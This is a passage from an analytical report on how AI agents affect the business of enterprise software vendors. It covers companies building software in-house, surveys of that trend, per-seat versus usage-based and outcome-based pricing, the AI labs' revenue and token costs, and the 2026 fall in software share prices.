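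*Starbucks taps AI to cut reliance on Microsoft, IBM software* (Sirtori and Ford, 2026) reports that Starbucks is using AI to develop its own tools, which could replace Microsoft software for tracking inventory and IBM software for managing maintenance. The company spends about $400 million a year on software, according to Semafor's *Starbucks starts vibe coding enterprise stack*. So far, Microsoft and IBM have lost only a possible renewal. Some of the new tools could be in use by the end of 2027 if tests go well, according to the news site The State of AI, which is separate from Benaich's report.

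The drug company Sanofi, with about 75,000 employees, is reducing its use of ServiceNow, which sells software for handling internal requests such as reports of broken equipment. 李 reports that Sanofi wants agents it builds itself to take over 80% of the work done by ServiceNow, other programs and outside contractors, saving at least $10 million a year. Its digital chief has met considerable resistance from his team. The agents rely on software from the start-up Elementum and data stored with Snowflake, so Sanofi would still pay other vendors.

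Such stories can become exaggerated. When the chief executive of Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that it had shut down Salesforce, many people thought AI had replaced the software. He later explained that Klarna had brought scattered company data together in its own system, using a database from another vendor, Neo4j. Martin also points out that Anthropic has been hiring Salesforce developers. Because Anthropic makes Claude Code, it could presumably build its own customer software more easily than most companies.

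### How many customers are doing this

The best-known figure comes from the consultancy McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), in which 32% of respondents said their organization had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build the same thing with coding agents. McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries online between 4 May and 8 June and weighted the answers by each country's share of the world economy. Many respondents were senior, including more than 600 top executives, and 36% worked for organizations with annual revenue above $1 billion.

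McKinsey put this question only to people whose organizations regularly use AI, nearly nine in ten of the sample, so the share among all organizations is probably a little lower. It doesn't publish the question's wording, but the chart's heading refers to organizations that decided against buying "one or more additional software products or features". "Additional" suggests they skipped new purchases, whereas Greenleaf and Curative cancelled existing contracts. In Larch's accounts, most of the effect would appear as fewer new customers or fewer added seats.

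The share was highest in technology companies, at 41%, and lowest in the public sector, at 17%. Healthcare reached 39%, but only 47 people from that industry answered, so the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower. Only about 20% of respondents said their organizations used coding agents widely, so some of the decisions may have followed a small trial, before anyone had maintained an in-house program for long.

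The survey also can't show how much money vendors lost. For example, 32 of 100 companies that each spend $1 million a year on software might each decide against one purchase. If each purchase was a $10,000 extra feature, vendors would lose $320,000, or 0.3% of the 100 companies' software spending. If each was a $200,000 contract, they would lose $6.4 million, or 6.4%. McKinsey's 32% is compatible with both. It also includes organizations that might never have bought the product and any that later gave up on building it.

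Other surveys, which asked different questions, give higher figures. Rowand cites a Retool survey of 817 people in which 35% of teams had replaced at least one SaaS product with something they built. Retool sells tools for building internal software, so its audience may be unusually keen to build their own. The accounting firm EY (2026) polled at least 500 senior American managers and found that many organizations were developing their own software, but that most leaders were reconsidering their approach to AI because of token costs.

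Temporal's *State of Development 2026* (2026) surveyed 554 engineers and technical managers who already used AI agents, and found that 92.3% had tried to rebuild software they used to buy. More than a third of the respondents worked in the software industry. The 92.3% figure counts attempts, including any that ended like the start-up's replacement for Jira. In the same survey, 41.1% of respondents had problems with their agents at least once a day.

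## What happens to per-seat pricing when AI agents do the work?

A customer can stay with its vendor for years and still pay less each year, if it needs fewer accounts. The argument that AI agents will cause this has three steps:

1. Agents do work that employees used to do in the software.
2. The customer therefore needs fewer employees with accounts.
3. A vendor that charges for each account loses revenue.

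Activant's *The Digital Payroll* (2026) cites an example from the head of pricing at Intercom, which sells customer service software and an AI agent called Fin. If Fin let a customer cut its support team from 1,000 people to 200, a vendor charging per seat would lose 80% of its revenue from that customer just when its agent was most useful.

The research firm Gartner estimates that agents put up to $234 billion of spending on business applications at risk through 2030, about 20% of spending on SaaS applications, according to The CODEW's *Enterprise Software Watch* (2026). But if a customer gives up seats and spends the savings on the same vendor's agent, the vendor's revenue might not fall at all.

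### How much of the work can agents do?

In the second quarter of 2026, the investment firm ICONIQ surveyed about 305 executives at software companies that build AI products. In ICONIQ's *2026 State of AI Report* (2026), almost half said a person had to step in on at least 30% of the tasks they gave their agents. The agents most often failed partway through jobs with several steps. Only 5% of executives said their agents rarely needed a person, according to SaaStr (2026).

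The question was about agents that these companies use internally. Software companies should be better than most at setting up agents, so a property manager might get worse results. ICONIQ invests in software companies, including some that its research covers, and discloses that conflicts of interest "may be significant". But an investor in AI products has little reason to exaggerate how often agents fail, so this result is more credible than a flattering one would be.

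Agents can do better on repetitive work. Salesforce reports that its agent has handled 4.3 million inquiries on the company's help site and resolved 70% of them. Southwest Airlines' agent resolves only 20%.

Even if an AI agent handled 70% of support queries, a customer probably couldn't cut 70% of its support team, because the remaining queries would probably be harder. If they took twice as long as the average query, a team of 100 would still need 60 people, rather than the 30 it would need if they took the average time.

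### Do fewer employees need accounts?

A company whose staff get more done could employ fewer people or do more work. In ICONIQ's survey, 33% expected smaller teams and 45% expected a different mix of roles. Customer support and administration had shrunk, while research, sales and product design were growing. Per-seat pricing is therefore riskier for a vendor that sells to support teams than for one that sells to engineers.

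Customers can also cancel accounts without laying anyone off. Ten employees at a property management company might use Larch only to look up a lease now and then. If an agent can do that for them, the company can cancel all ten seats. The people who check the agent's work would still need accounts.

Vendors that don't charge per account are less exposed to this. Workday, which sells software for managing staff and finances, has traditionally charged by the customer's total number of employees, including those who never log in. It would lose revenue if the customer employed fewer people, but not if the same people used Workday less.

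### Can the vendor raise prices or charge agents?

Salesforce has raised its prices. Its Enterprise plans started at $165 per user per month in mid-2025, according to CRN's *Salesforce Reveals Price Raises, New Payment Packages Amid AI Investments*. The Core edition, which Salesforce launched in September 2026 and compares with the old Enterprise edition, costs $195. That 18% increase is enough to make up for losing 15% of seats. A vendor that lost 40% of its seats would need to charge 67% more for each remaining seat to keep the same revenue.

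Part of the increase pays for extra products, such as the messaging program Slack, and existing customers can keep their old plans at the old price. According to TechRadar's *Salesforce says per-user pricing will be new AI norm*, Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, argued that tools up to ten times as valuable could justify three to four times the price, and he wasn't worried about customers employing fewer people. So far, list prices have risen much less than that.

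The vendor can also charge for what agents do. An agent works around the clock and may look up far more records than a person would, so usage could reach a new high even if the number of accounts halved. Atlassian, which makes Jira, planned to start billing for most of its new usage meters on 3 December 2026. These meters count AI credits, steps in automated workflows and some customer requests that an agent resolves, according to Nordqvist's *AI agents are changing how businesses pay for software* (2026). Microsoft planned to turn on usage billing by default from 1 December for new Copilot Business licenses sold through partners, according to Frontier's *Microsoft Makes Metered AI Default-On for Copilot Business CSP Sales* (2026).

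How much a software vendor can charge for an agent's work depends heavily on whose agent does it. Another company's agent usually reaches the vendor's data through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. Workday gives customers a yearly allowance of these requests and charges 60 credits for every 10,000 above it, according to *Workday Flex Credits and Platform Entitlements* (2026), a note by the software licensing advisers Redress Compliance. Above the allowance, an outside agent that needs 50 requests to finish a task therefore uses 0.3 credits. Workday's own agents use between 1 and 750 credits per action, according to Redress Compliance's *Workday Flex Credits and the Platform Entitlement Clock* (2026). Workday can charge for outside agents, but it would probably earn much more if customers used its own.

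### A vendor loses 400 seats

Suppose a vendor sells 1,000 seats at $1,200 each a year. Its customers start using agents and cut the number of seats to 600, so the vendor loses $480,000 in annual revenue. If it then sells its own agent at $1 per resolved query, it has to resolve 480,000 queries a year to recover that revenue.

| | Revenue | Cost of delivery | Gross profit | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
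| 1,000 seats | $1,200,000 | $240,000 | $960,000 | 80% |
| 600 seats, no agent | $720,000 | $144,000 | $576,000 | 80% |
| 600 seats and 480,000 resolutions at $1, each costing $0.30 | $1,200,000 | $288,000 | $912,000 | 76% |
| The same, but each resolution sells for $0.50 | $960,000 | $288,000 | $672,000 | 70% |
| The same, but each sells for $1 and costs $1.50 | $1,200,000 | $864,000 | $336,000 | 28% |

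In the third row, revenue is the same as at the start, but gross profit is $48,000 lower because inference makes resolutions cost more to deliver than seats per dollar of revenue. The vendor would need about 549,000 resolutions to recover its original gross profit. The table also assumes that the cost of serving seats falls in proportion to their number. If the vendor still spent $240,000 on servers and support for the remaining 600 seats, its gross margin in the third row would be 68% instead of 76%.

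The 50-cent price in the fourth row is realistic. Activant reports that HubSpot began charging $0.50 per resolved conversation in April 2026, half the price in the example.

In the last row, where the cost is $1.50, the vendor would have been better off not selling an agent. Costs can get that high. One company in ICONIQ's research budgeted ten cents for each run of an automated workflow, but the cost rose past $1.50 as agents retried and corrected themselves. Failed attempts can also raise the cost of each resolved query. If every attempt costs $0.30 and the agent resolves 70% of queries, each resolved query costs $0.43. If it resolves only 20%, like Southwest's, each one costs $1.50.

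Whether 480,000 resolutions is a realistic target depends on the kind of work. That target works out to 1,200 a year for each lost seat, or about five per working day. Many support employees answer more than five simple questions a day, so a vendor of customer service software could recover the lost revenue and more. Larch would find this harder, because if an agent took over from an employee who renewed 100 leases a year, Larch would have to charge $10 per renewal to make up for the lost $1,000 seat.

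Activant cites a more optimistic model from the data company PitchBook, in which vendors go from charging $1,200 per seat to $10,000 per automated workflow. The new price is about eight times the old one, but an automated workflow can replace several people. If it removes more than eight seats, the vendor earns less than before.

Actual margins on AI products seem to be lower than the example assumes. The companies in ICONIQ's survey reported an average of 45% for 2025 and projected 53% for 2026 and 59% for 2027. If the vendor in the example had a 53% margin on its agent, its overall margin would be 69%. Executives have a reason to be optimistic about their own products, as does ICONIQ, and many executives may not know their costs. DigitalRoute's *The State of AI Monetization 2026* (2026) surveyed 631 senior staff and found that only 8% were fully confident about what their AI features cost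 to deliver. DigitalRoute sells software for tracking usage, so it benefits when companies worry about these costs.

Inference is getting cheaper, but agents may use more of it. Activant cites a Gartner projection that the full cost of resolving a customer service query with AI could exceed $3 by 2030.

### Who pays when the agent fails?

Vendors can charge for agents by the seat, by usage, by outcome or with a mixture.

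| Pricing | What the customer pays for | If the agent needs many attempts | If the agent fails | The customer's bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-seat | Each account | Vendor pays for the extra inference | Customer still pays | Easy to predict |
| Usage-based | Each action or request | Customer pays more | Customer still pays | Hard to predict |
| Outcome-based | Each finished result | Vendor pays for the extra inference | Vendor earns nothing | Depends on the number of results |
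| Mixed | A subscription, plus usage or results above an allowance | Vendor pays up to the allowance, then usually the customer | Depends on the contract | Predictable up to the allowance |

Usage-based pricing protects vendors from the cost of heavy users. Activant reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, abandoned its flat $20 seats after its heaviest users ran up large bills for AI models. Among the companies in ICONIQ's survey that charge by usage, 84% pass at least some inference costs on to customers, according to SaaStr. Customers might then pay more when a ten-cent task ends up costing $1.50.

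Customers tend to dislike usage-based pricing. Activant cites a survey by the software company Zylo in which four in five IT managers had received unexpected charges from it and 61% had cut projects because of unplanned cost increases. SAP's finance chief said buyers "rave about consumption in theory" and then ask for something more predictable.

The investment bank Piper Sandler asked software companies' partners, who help to sell and install their products, what pricing customers preferred. Only 7% named outcome-based pricing, while 37% named mixed pricing, 29% add-on subscriptions and 16% pure usage pricing. Outcome-based pricing moves the risk of failure to the vendor, but the customer doesn't know how many results it will have to pay for, and it needs to agree with the vendor on what counts as one.

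### When is a query resolved?

Intercom charges $0.99 when its AI agent, Fin, resolves a query. Sher explains in *Fin AI Agent outcomes* that a query counts as resolved if the person confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. A business can therefore pay $0.99 when someone gives up in frustration without saying so. Intercom cancels the charge if that person later returns to the same conversation for more help, and it doesn't charge when someone asks for a human.

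These terms are broader than those in Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, which describes Fin as charging only when a customer confirmed that the answer had worked. Intercom has also changed the billing unit from "resolutions" to "outcomes", according to its help site. An outcome can include a planned handoff, in which Fin might collect some details and then pass the conversation to an employee. The business then pays both Intercom's $0.99 charge and the employee who finishes the job.

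Salesforce has similar rules for its Help Agent, which costs $2 per resolution. At launch, Salesforce promised not to charge if a customer "walks away unhappy". But Martin's *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options* asked what happens if someone closes the browser tab. Salesforce can't tell whether a customer who leaves without giving feedback is satisfied or has gone to a competitor. If the customer and the agent have exchanged enough messages, it counts the query as resolved after two hours, or after ten minutes for phone queries.

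If people who give up are counted as resolutions, a business pays more for each problem solved. Suppose Salesforce charges $2 per resolution and bills a business for 70, but in ten of those cases the person had given up. The business pays $140 for 60 solved problems, or $2.33 each.

It can also be hard to tell whether the agent caused the result. If Larch's agent reminds a tenant about late rent and the tenant pays the next day, the tenant might have paid anyway. Other results arrive long after the work. Activant gives the example of disputed card payments, where a vendor that charges for each dispute won might wait weeks to learn whether it has earned anything. Customer service queries are short, numerous and similar, so Larch would probably find it easier to bill for a resolved query than for a well-managed building.

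Outcome-based pricing can also keep savings from reaching the customer. Parloa, which sells AI customer service agents, points out that if an agent cuts the time per call from eight minutes to four, the vendor's costs fall but the customer's bill stays the same.

### What Salesforce, Workday and Intercom charge now

These are the main list prices and billing units. Large customers often negotiate discounts.

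| Vendor | What the customer pays for | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce | One agent action | $0.10 |
| Salesforce | One conversation | $2 |
| Salesforce | One query resolved by the Help Agent | $2 |
| Salesforce | Unlimited agent use by one employee, as an add-on | From $125 a month |
| Salesforce | One seat in the Core, Advanced or Max edition | $195, $395 or $550 a month |
| Workday | One agent action | 1 to 750 credits |
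| Intercom | One resolved query or planned handoff | $0.99 |
| Intercom | One sales lead that meets the customer's criteria | $9.99 |

Salesforce has repeatedly changed how it charges for AI agents. In 2024 it launched Agentforce, its product for building and running agents, at $2 per conversation. It then decided that one price didn't suit every job, and compared the problem to paying a lawyer $300 an hour but a neighbor's teenager $30 to mow the lawn. In May 2025, it introduced credits that customers spend on each action (Salesforce, 2025).

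By the end of that year, Benioff was promoting per-user pricing again because customers wanted predictable bills. Salesforce also began offering large customers unlimited use of its agents for a fixed fee over two or three years. Its chief revenue officer accepted that the company would lose money on some of these deals, according to Forrester's *AI Agents Become Economic Actors*. Salesforce added the price per resolution in July 2026 and introduced the new editions, which combine seats with a stock of credits, in September.

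Most of the older options remain, and the choice can greatly affect the bill. Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing* gives the example of a shop whose agent answers 20 questions a day about where an order is. Each question takes two actions, so at 10 cents per action, 600 questions a month cost $120. They would cost $1,200 at $2 per conversation, or $840 at $2 per resolution if the agent resolved 70% of them. Paying per conversation is cheaper than paying per action only when conversations average more than 20 actions.

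The bundled credits are a small part of what customers pay for. A business with 100 users on the Max edition pays $660,000 a year at list price. The edition includes 2.75 million credits, which would cost $13,750 separately, or about 2% of the bill if this is a yearly allowance for the whole business, as it was in the edition's predecessor. Salesforce's new pricing therefore does little to protect the company if customers cut seats.

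Workday has kept its subscription and added credits. According to Workday's *Flex Credits*, customers buy a year's supply and can top it up at any time. Workday deducts credits when an agent completes an action, regardless of how much inference the action needed, so Workday bears the cost of retries. It warns customers when they have used 80%, 90% and 100% of their credits. This is less of a reversal than Salesforce's changes, because customers still commit to a yearly sum.

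Intercom, now renamed Fin, has kept its price at $0.99 per resolution while expanding what that price covers. Businesses that use its Fin agent with another company's customer service software pay at least $49 a month, which includes 50 resolutions, according to Fin. In June 2026, Salesforce agreed to buy the company for about $3.6 billion and expected to complete the purchase between November and January (Salesforce, 2026). Salesforce would then own one agent priced at $2 per resolution and another priced at $0.99.

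### How far has pricing changed?

In ICONIQ's survey, the share of companies using usage-based pricing rose from 35% to 42% in six months, and the share using outcome-based pricing rose from 18% to 23%. Subscriptions were still the most common, at 57%. If the earlier survey was about the same size, differences between the two samples could explain changes this small. But SaaStr cites an index of 500 software and AI companies in which the number selling credits also rose, from 35 to 79 during 2025.

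Customers report something similar. In Futurum Group's *Salesforce’s Agentforce Help Agent Bets on Pay-Per-Resolution, Will Enterprises Trust the Model?*, 18.7% of 830 people who make decisions about business software said their organization used outcome-based pricing. An organization with only one such contract would count, so the figure doesn't measure the share of spending.

Activant goes much further and writes that per-seat pricing is "on its way out". It invested in Metronome, which makes software for usage-based billing and which Stripe recently bought, so it has had a financial interest in this change. But it also reports that ServiceNow, Atlassian and Workday all combine subscriptions with usage charges and are earning more from AI without losing seats.

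Little spending seems to have moved to usage-based pricing. DVC's *State of AI* (2026), which is unrelated to Benaich's report, cites an estimate by the investment firm Coatue that only 3.8% of spending on traditional SaaS is usage-based. DVC is an investor that promotes AI companies in its portfolio and argues that usage-based pricing works better than seats when AI does the work, so it has no obvious reason to choose a low figure. The estimate is compatible with ICONIQ's 42%, because a vendor that earns nearly all its revenue from seats and a little from credits counts as using both.

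## Where is the new spending on AI going?

Most of the new spending goes to the AI labs (the companies that develop the most advanced models), especially OpenAI and Anthropic. Little of it seems to have come at the expense of software vendors so far. By one estimate, only 9% of this year's increase in business spending on AI moved from software budgets to AI-native companies.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

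The State of AI Report puts the two labs' combined run-rate revenue at about $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion in late summer, according to Park's *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026*. A run rate is annualized, so the labs had not earned $105 billion by then. If the rate rose steadily over eight months, they earned about $45 billion in that time.

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, gives the same two figures. Most of the growth came from Anthropic, whose run rate rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to a reported $65 billion at the end of July. OpenAI's run rate tripled in a year to more than $40 billion.

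OpenAI and Anthropic count sales through cloud platforms differently. Suppose a customer pays a platform $100 for tokens and the platform passes on $70. OpenAI would record $70 of revenue, but Anthropic would record the full $100. The combined figure therefore overstates what the labs keep. It also includes what consumers pay for chatbots, little of which comes from the budgets companies use to buy Salesforce or Larch.

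Growth may have slowed slightly during the year. The combined rate nearly doubled in the first quarter, to about $55 billion, and then took about four months to double again. You and Bye warn against taking this literally because the dates and amounts are too uncertain.

### Why bills rise while AI gets cheaper

The State of AI Report also says that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023. Researchers measure this kind of fall by choosing a score on a test and tracking the price of the cheapest model that reaches it. Epoch AI did this for six tests in 2025. On one of them, matching GPT-3's score cost $60 per million tokens in November 2021. By March 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $2 and scored much higher.

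If costs fall 47% a quarter, a job that costs $1.00 today would cost $0.08 after a year, a fall of about 92% (1 − 0.53^4), or nearly 13-fold. Epoch AI found falls of between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score, so the report's figure is near the slow end of that range.

The prices customers pay have fallen more slowly, partly because many buy newer models rather than paying less for last year's performance. American businesses paid $1.15 per million tokens in March and 68 cents by early September, a fall of 41% in about six months, according to Ramp payment data reported in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026). If the price had fallen 47% a quarter, it would have been about 32 cents.

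Lower token prices also don't guarantee cheaper answers. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) built a price index from 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models, and found that reasoning models had kept buyers' prices from falling even though token rates were lower. These models write out long intermediate steps before they answer, and customers pay for those tokens too.

Customers of OpenRouter, which gives developers access to models from many labs, spent 8.4 times as much in late November as in early January, according to the company's *State of AI 2026* (2026). The average price per token fell 84%, but customers bought 52 times as many tokens.

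Agents account for much of this growth because they send earlier instructions, files and results back to the model at each step. In October, the average agent request on OpenRouter contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for requests that appeared to come from people. Agent requests cost less per token in mid-November, at 12 cents per million tokens compared with 41 cents for people's requests. At those prices, an agent request would still cost about a cent, seven times as much as a person's, and an agent may make dozens of requests to finish one job.

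Price cuts alone would probably have raised spending very little. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimated that a 1% price cut increases use by just over 1% in the short run. If the increase were 1.1%, halving the price would raise total spending by only about 7%. The estimate predates most of this year's growth in agents, which gave customers reasons to buy more tokens even without a price cut.

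### Is the money coming from software vendors?

The most detailed estimate is in Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), which the venture capital firm published in November. It puts business spending on deploying AI at $177 billion by September 2026, 5.4 times the $33 billion spent in 2025. Menlo also writes of an increase "more than four times" the size of last year's market. This counts only the added spending, which was more than $140 billion.

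The growth rate may still be too high. SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026) describes the $177 billion as what businesses will spend in 2026, while Menlo describes it as a level they reached by September. Menlo's description fits the labs' revenue better. Menlo attributes 69% of the spending, or $122 billion, to the labs. That is more than OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate in August, and their revenue for the whole year will probably be lower than the August rate because they started at $30 billion. Google's share can explain only part of the difference. If the $177 billion is an annual rate, Menlo is comparing the pace of spending late in 2026 with the total for 2025, which exaggerates the growth.

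Menlo asked about 400 American decision-makers which budgets had paid for their additional AI spending. The amounts below come from applying their answers to a $140 billion increase in AI spending.

| Source of the additional money | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| New budgets | 55% | $77 billion |
| Labor and other budgets | About 23% | $32 billion |
| Software budgets, kept by established vendors | 13% | $18 billion |
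| Software budgets, moved to AI-native companies | 9% | $12.6 billion |

Software budgets therefore supplied 22% of the increase, though SaaStr's headline applies that share to the whole $177 billion. Established vendors kept more than half of it because customers converted seats into AI products from the same companies.

The $12.6 billion that moved elsewhere is about 2% of the market for SaaS applications, which Menlo puts at more than $600 billion. Menlo also estimates that AI cut that market's growth from 13% to 11%, or by about $12 billion. The two figures are so close that they may be the same estimate, so the second only weakly confirms the first.

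Respondents can say which budget paid for AI, but it's harder for them to know what they would have bought without it. Suppose a property manager creates a $50,000 AI budget and drops a plan to add 20 Larch seats. The $50,000 could count as new money in Menlo's survey, even though Larch has missed out on $20,000 a year. The survey could therefore understate what vendors lose.

Vendors can also lose revenue when AI spending comes from labor budgets, though usually much less than the amount spent. If the property manager pays for an agent by not replacing two employees who earned $50,000 each, the agent's supplier might collect up to $100,000, while Larch loses two seats worth $2,000.

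The respondents control a little over $4 billion of AI spending, about 2% of Menlo's total. A few heavy users have a large effect on the results. Companies spent an average of about 2.5 times what they had planned on AI, but the median was only 1.2 times. A typical Larch customer is probably closer to the median.

Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so it benefits if people believe that the market is huge and that Anthropic leads it. It also invests in SaaS companies, which gives it a reason to argue that AI isn't taking their revenue. Menlo's total is at least plausible. You and Bye cite the research firm Exponential View's estimate that generative AI was bringing in about $175 billion a year in June, including consumer spending.

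That estimate avoids double counting. If a customer pays a start-up $100 for an agent and the start-up pays a lab $50 for the model, adding the two companies' revenue gives $150, although the customer spent only $100.

### Labs as competitors

The labs' share of business spending on AI rose from 50% to 69% in a year, according to Menlo Ventures. The labs earn money by selling access to their models and, increasingly, finished applications.

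| Application | Business spending in 2026 | Leading suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | $34.0 billion | AI labs, with $24 billion |
| Chatbots | $25.0 billion | |
| Customer service and support | $2.7 billion | Sierra, Decagon |
| IT departments | $1.6 billion | ServiceNow, with 91% |
| Sales | $1.4 billion | Clay, Monaco |
| Marketing | $1.2 billion | |
| Human resources | $0.9 billion | Workday, with 68% |

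The last five rows are closest to what Salesforce, ServiceNow, Workday and HubSpot sell. They total $7.8 billion, about a tenth of the $77.3 billion that Menlo counts for AI applications. The market for specialized AI products is therefore still small compared with the market for the software they might replace.

General-purpose AI tools could do more damage to software companies than specialized ones. A salesperson can ask a chatbot to write a sales email or use a coding agent to build a customer list, and the spending on neither tool would appear under "sales". The AI labs' coding agents, which some customers use to replace software they rent, brought in $24 billion this year, up from $1 billion last year.

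OpenAI might also start charging like a software vendor. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Goldman Sachs conference in September that she would like business customers to pay for completed work instead of tokens, Roytburg reports. Intercom uses this outcome-based pricing for Fin. If OpenAI offered to resolve customer queries at a fixed price, a business could compare that offer directly with the software vendors' agents.

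### AI-native companies and their suppliers

AI-native companies compete with different parts of the software industry. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, which competes mainly with coding agents from the AI labs. Sierra sells customer service agents and competes with Salesforce and Intercom. Harvey sells AI tools to lawyers. Junior lawyers do much of the work these tools could take over, and their wages don't come from software budgets.

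These companies are small next to the labs. The AI news site The Decoder reported in spring 2026 that Cognition had passed $500 million in revenue, about half a percent of the labs' combined run rate in August. Menlo estimates that Sierra's entire field, customer service and support, is worth $2.7 billion, and Sierra shares it with Decagon and others.

Investors still expect a lot from such companies. Newcomer and Bessemer Venture Partners' *The AI 100* (2026), a November ranking of private AI companies, puts the combined valuation of its hundred companies at around $3.5 trillion. Anthropic, which was about to go public, came first. Fal, which runs AI models that generate images and video, had just raised $1.3 billion. Start-ups with that much money can afford to sell below cost for years, which might force established vendors to cut their prices.

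Most AI-native companies buy models from the labs, which may also compete with them. Suppose a start-up sells an agent for $100 a month and pays a lab $50 for the model. If the lab launches a similar agent for $80 and the start-up matches that price, it has only $30 left for staff, marketing and everything else. The lab pays only the cost of running the model for its own agent.

Established vendors such as Salesforce and ServiceNow are also major customers of both OpenAI and Anthropic, for internal use and for the products they sell, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic, OpenAI Hold Majority Of Startup AI Revenue*. Some of the money a customer pays Salesforce for an agent therefore goes to a lab, even if the customer stays with its existing vendor.

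Open models, which companies can download, would reduce this dependence. They handled 73% of tokens on OpenRouter in one November week, although closed models still accounted for nearly three-quarters of the spending there. According to Menlo Ventures, open models account for 19% of usage but only 4% of spending. Only 3.6% of businesses on Ramp use open or Chinese models. OpenRouter's customers chose a service designed for comparing models, so they are probably much more willing to switch than most companies. A start-up with good programmers could be equally flexible.

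Independent companies can also grow while the labs do. Spending on coding tools not made by the labs rose 2.9-fold to $10 billion. This growth weakens the view, which The Decoder attributes to Sequoia and other investors, that most of the value in AI belongs to the model makers. Still, $24 billion of the $34 billion spent on coding went to the labs.

### Are customers getting their money's worth?

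Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, argued in October in *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector* that AI had delivered "zero financial payoff" to American companies outside technology. Lichtenberg (2026) describes his evidence in *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*. Slok compared the "Magnificent 7", very large technology companies including Microsoft and Nvidia, with the other 493 companies in the S&P 500 share index. Profit margins and inflation-adjusted revenue per worker were rising for the seven and flat for the rest. He also found no sign of AI in a measure of national productivity from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco.

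This is good evidence against a large gain across the economy, but small gains could go unnoticed. If a company with $1 billion in revenue and $100 million in profit spends $2 million on AI and saves $4 million, it doubles its money, but its profit margin rises only from 10% to 10.2%. Margins could also stay flat because competitors all adopt AI and pass the savings on to their customers. And the 493 include technology companies such as Salesforce and ServiceNow, so the comparison doesn't fully separate technology companies from the rest.

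Goldman Sachs' chief economist, Jan Hatzius, expects AI investment to pay off eventually through higher productivity and profits. He thinks this could happen through disruption in the labor market, which would hurt the economy at first. Goldman has found that in American industries outside manufacturing, employment grows more slowly where more companies use AI. This could mean that AI is replacing workers, or that companies in struggling industries are turning to AI to save money. Either would hurt vendors that charge per seat.

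Surveys of customers offer some support to both sides. In *AI adoption in 2026*, Benaich (2026) points out that 37% of respondents to McKinsey's survey attributed at least some positive effect on earnings to AI, but he stresses that this effect is self-reported and doesn't show what earnings would have been without AI. In a September survey for VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), only 10% of organizations had a figure for their return on AI infrastructure that their finance team had reviewed, yet 63% planned to adopt another computing platform for AI within a year. The lack of a reviewed figure doesn't mean that these organizations are losing money, but many plan to buy more without knowing their return.

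Stanford's AI100, a long-running study of AI and its effects on society, concluded in November that AI "is not yet paying its way" (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). The Decoder reported in the spring that two leading labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, were together spending over $30 billion a year more than they took in, mostly because of training costs.

Menlo Ventures gives a more favorable figure of $1.70 in revenue from deployed AI for every dollar spent on developing models. But suppliers must also pay for inference. If they kept half of the $1.70 after paying for it, they would have 85 cents to cover each dollar of development. They would need a gross margin of about 59% to break even, before paying for sales staff and offices.

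### Will the spending last?

Some customers have started to economize. Roytburg reports that Ramp's top 1% of spenders, who provide about 80% of OpenAI and Anthropic's business revenue, cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August. The most advanced models' share of usage also fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September, as companies steered employees toward cheaper ones. On OpenRouter, spending has grown more slowly than token use since early October.

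*'AI's price tag is starting to shape its path through the enterprise'* (Kelly, 2026) reports a survey by the data software company Cloudera in which 89% of organizations had scaled back or redesigned their AI plans this year because of token costs. That 89% could include companies that now use more AI than before, since moving simple jobs to a cheaper model would count as redesigning their plans.

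AI adoption still has plenty of room to grow. Benaich cites a representative US Census Bureau survey from spring, in which only 19.8% of American businesses had used AI in a business function in the previous two weeks. Tinkoff and colleagues report that among large organizations in McKinsey's survey, the share using agents widely rose from 27% to 40% in a year, though it stayed at 22% among smaller ones. You and Bye expect the labs' revenue to keep growing for a while even if their models stop improving, because more people would adopt the existing ones.

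Slower spending on AI could help or hurt software vendors, depending on the cause. If customers decide that agents don't do enough useful work, they will have less reason to cut seats or replace their software, and Larch will be safer. If spending slows because tokens keep getting cheaper, agents will get cheaper for everyone, including Larch's competitors. The threat to software companies could then grow while the labs' revenue falls.

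## Why did software shares fall in 2026, and what do the prices show?

Software shares fell in early 2026 because investors doubted that vendors would keep growing once their customers had AI agents. New products from Anthropic set off the heaviest selling. But vendors' growth had already slowed and their shares had once been very expensive, so AI probably explains only part of the fall. By the autumn, broad measures of software shares had recovered to within about 5% of their level at the start of the year.

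### The fall

Shares in several large vendors had fallen well before January. Adobe's had lost 35% in twelve months and Salesforce's 27%, according to Morningstar's *For US software stocks, it’s been an AI bust, not a boom* (2025).

In January, Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent for office work. Bloomberg's *'Get Me Out'* reports that the S&P North American software index fell 15% that month, its worst month since October 2008. Some of the bad news had little to do with agents. Microsoft's shares dropped 10% in a day after it reported slower cloud sales growth, which made investors look harder at its AI spending.

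At the end of the month, Anthropic added plug-ins to Cowork for legal work, marketing, sales and data analysis. On 3 February, shares in Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, fell a record 16%, according to The Star's *US software stocks hit by Anthropic wake-up call on AI disruption* (2026). The legal tool was a modest product with a four-paragraph announcement. Ford and Reinicke (2026) explain in *Trillion-dollar tech wipeout ensnares all stocks in AI’s path* that investors were more worried about what Anthropic would release next.

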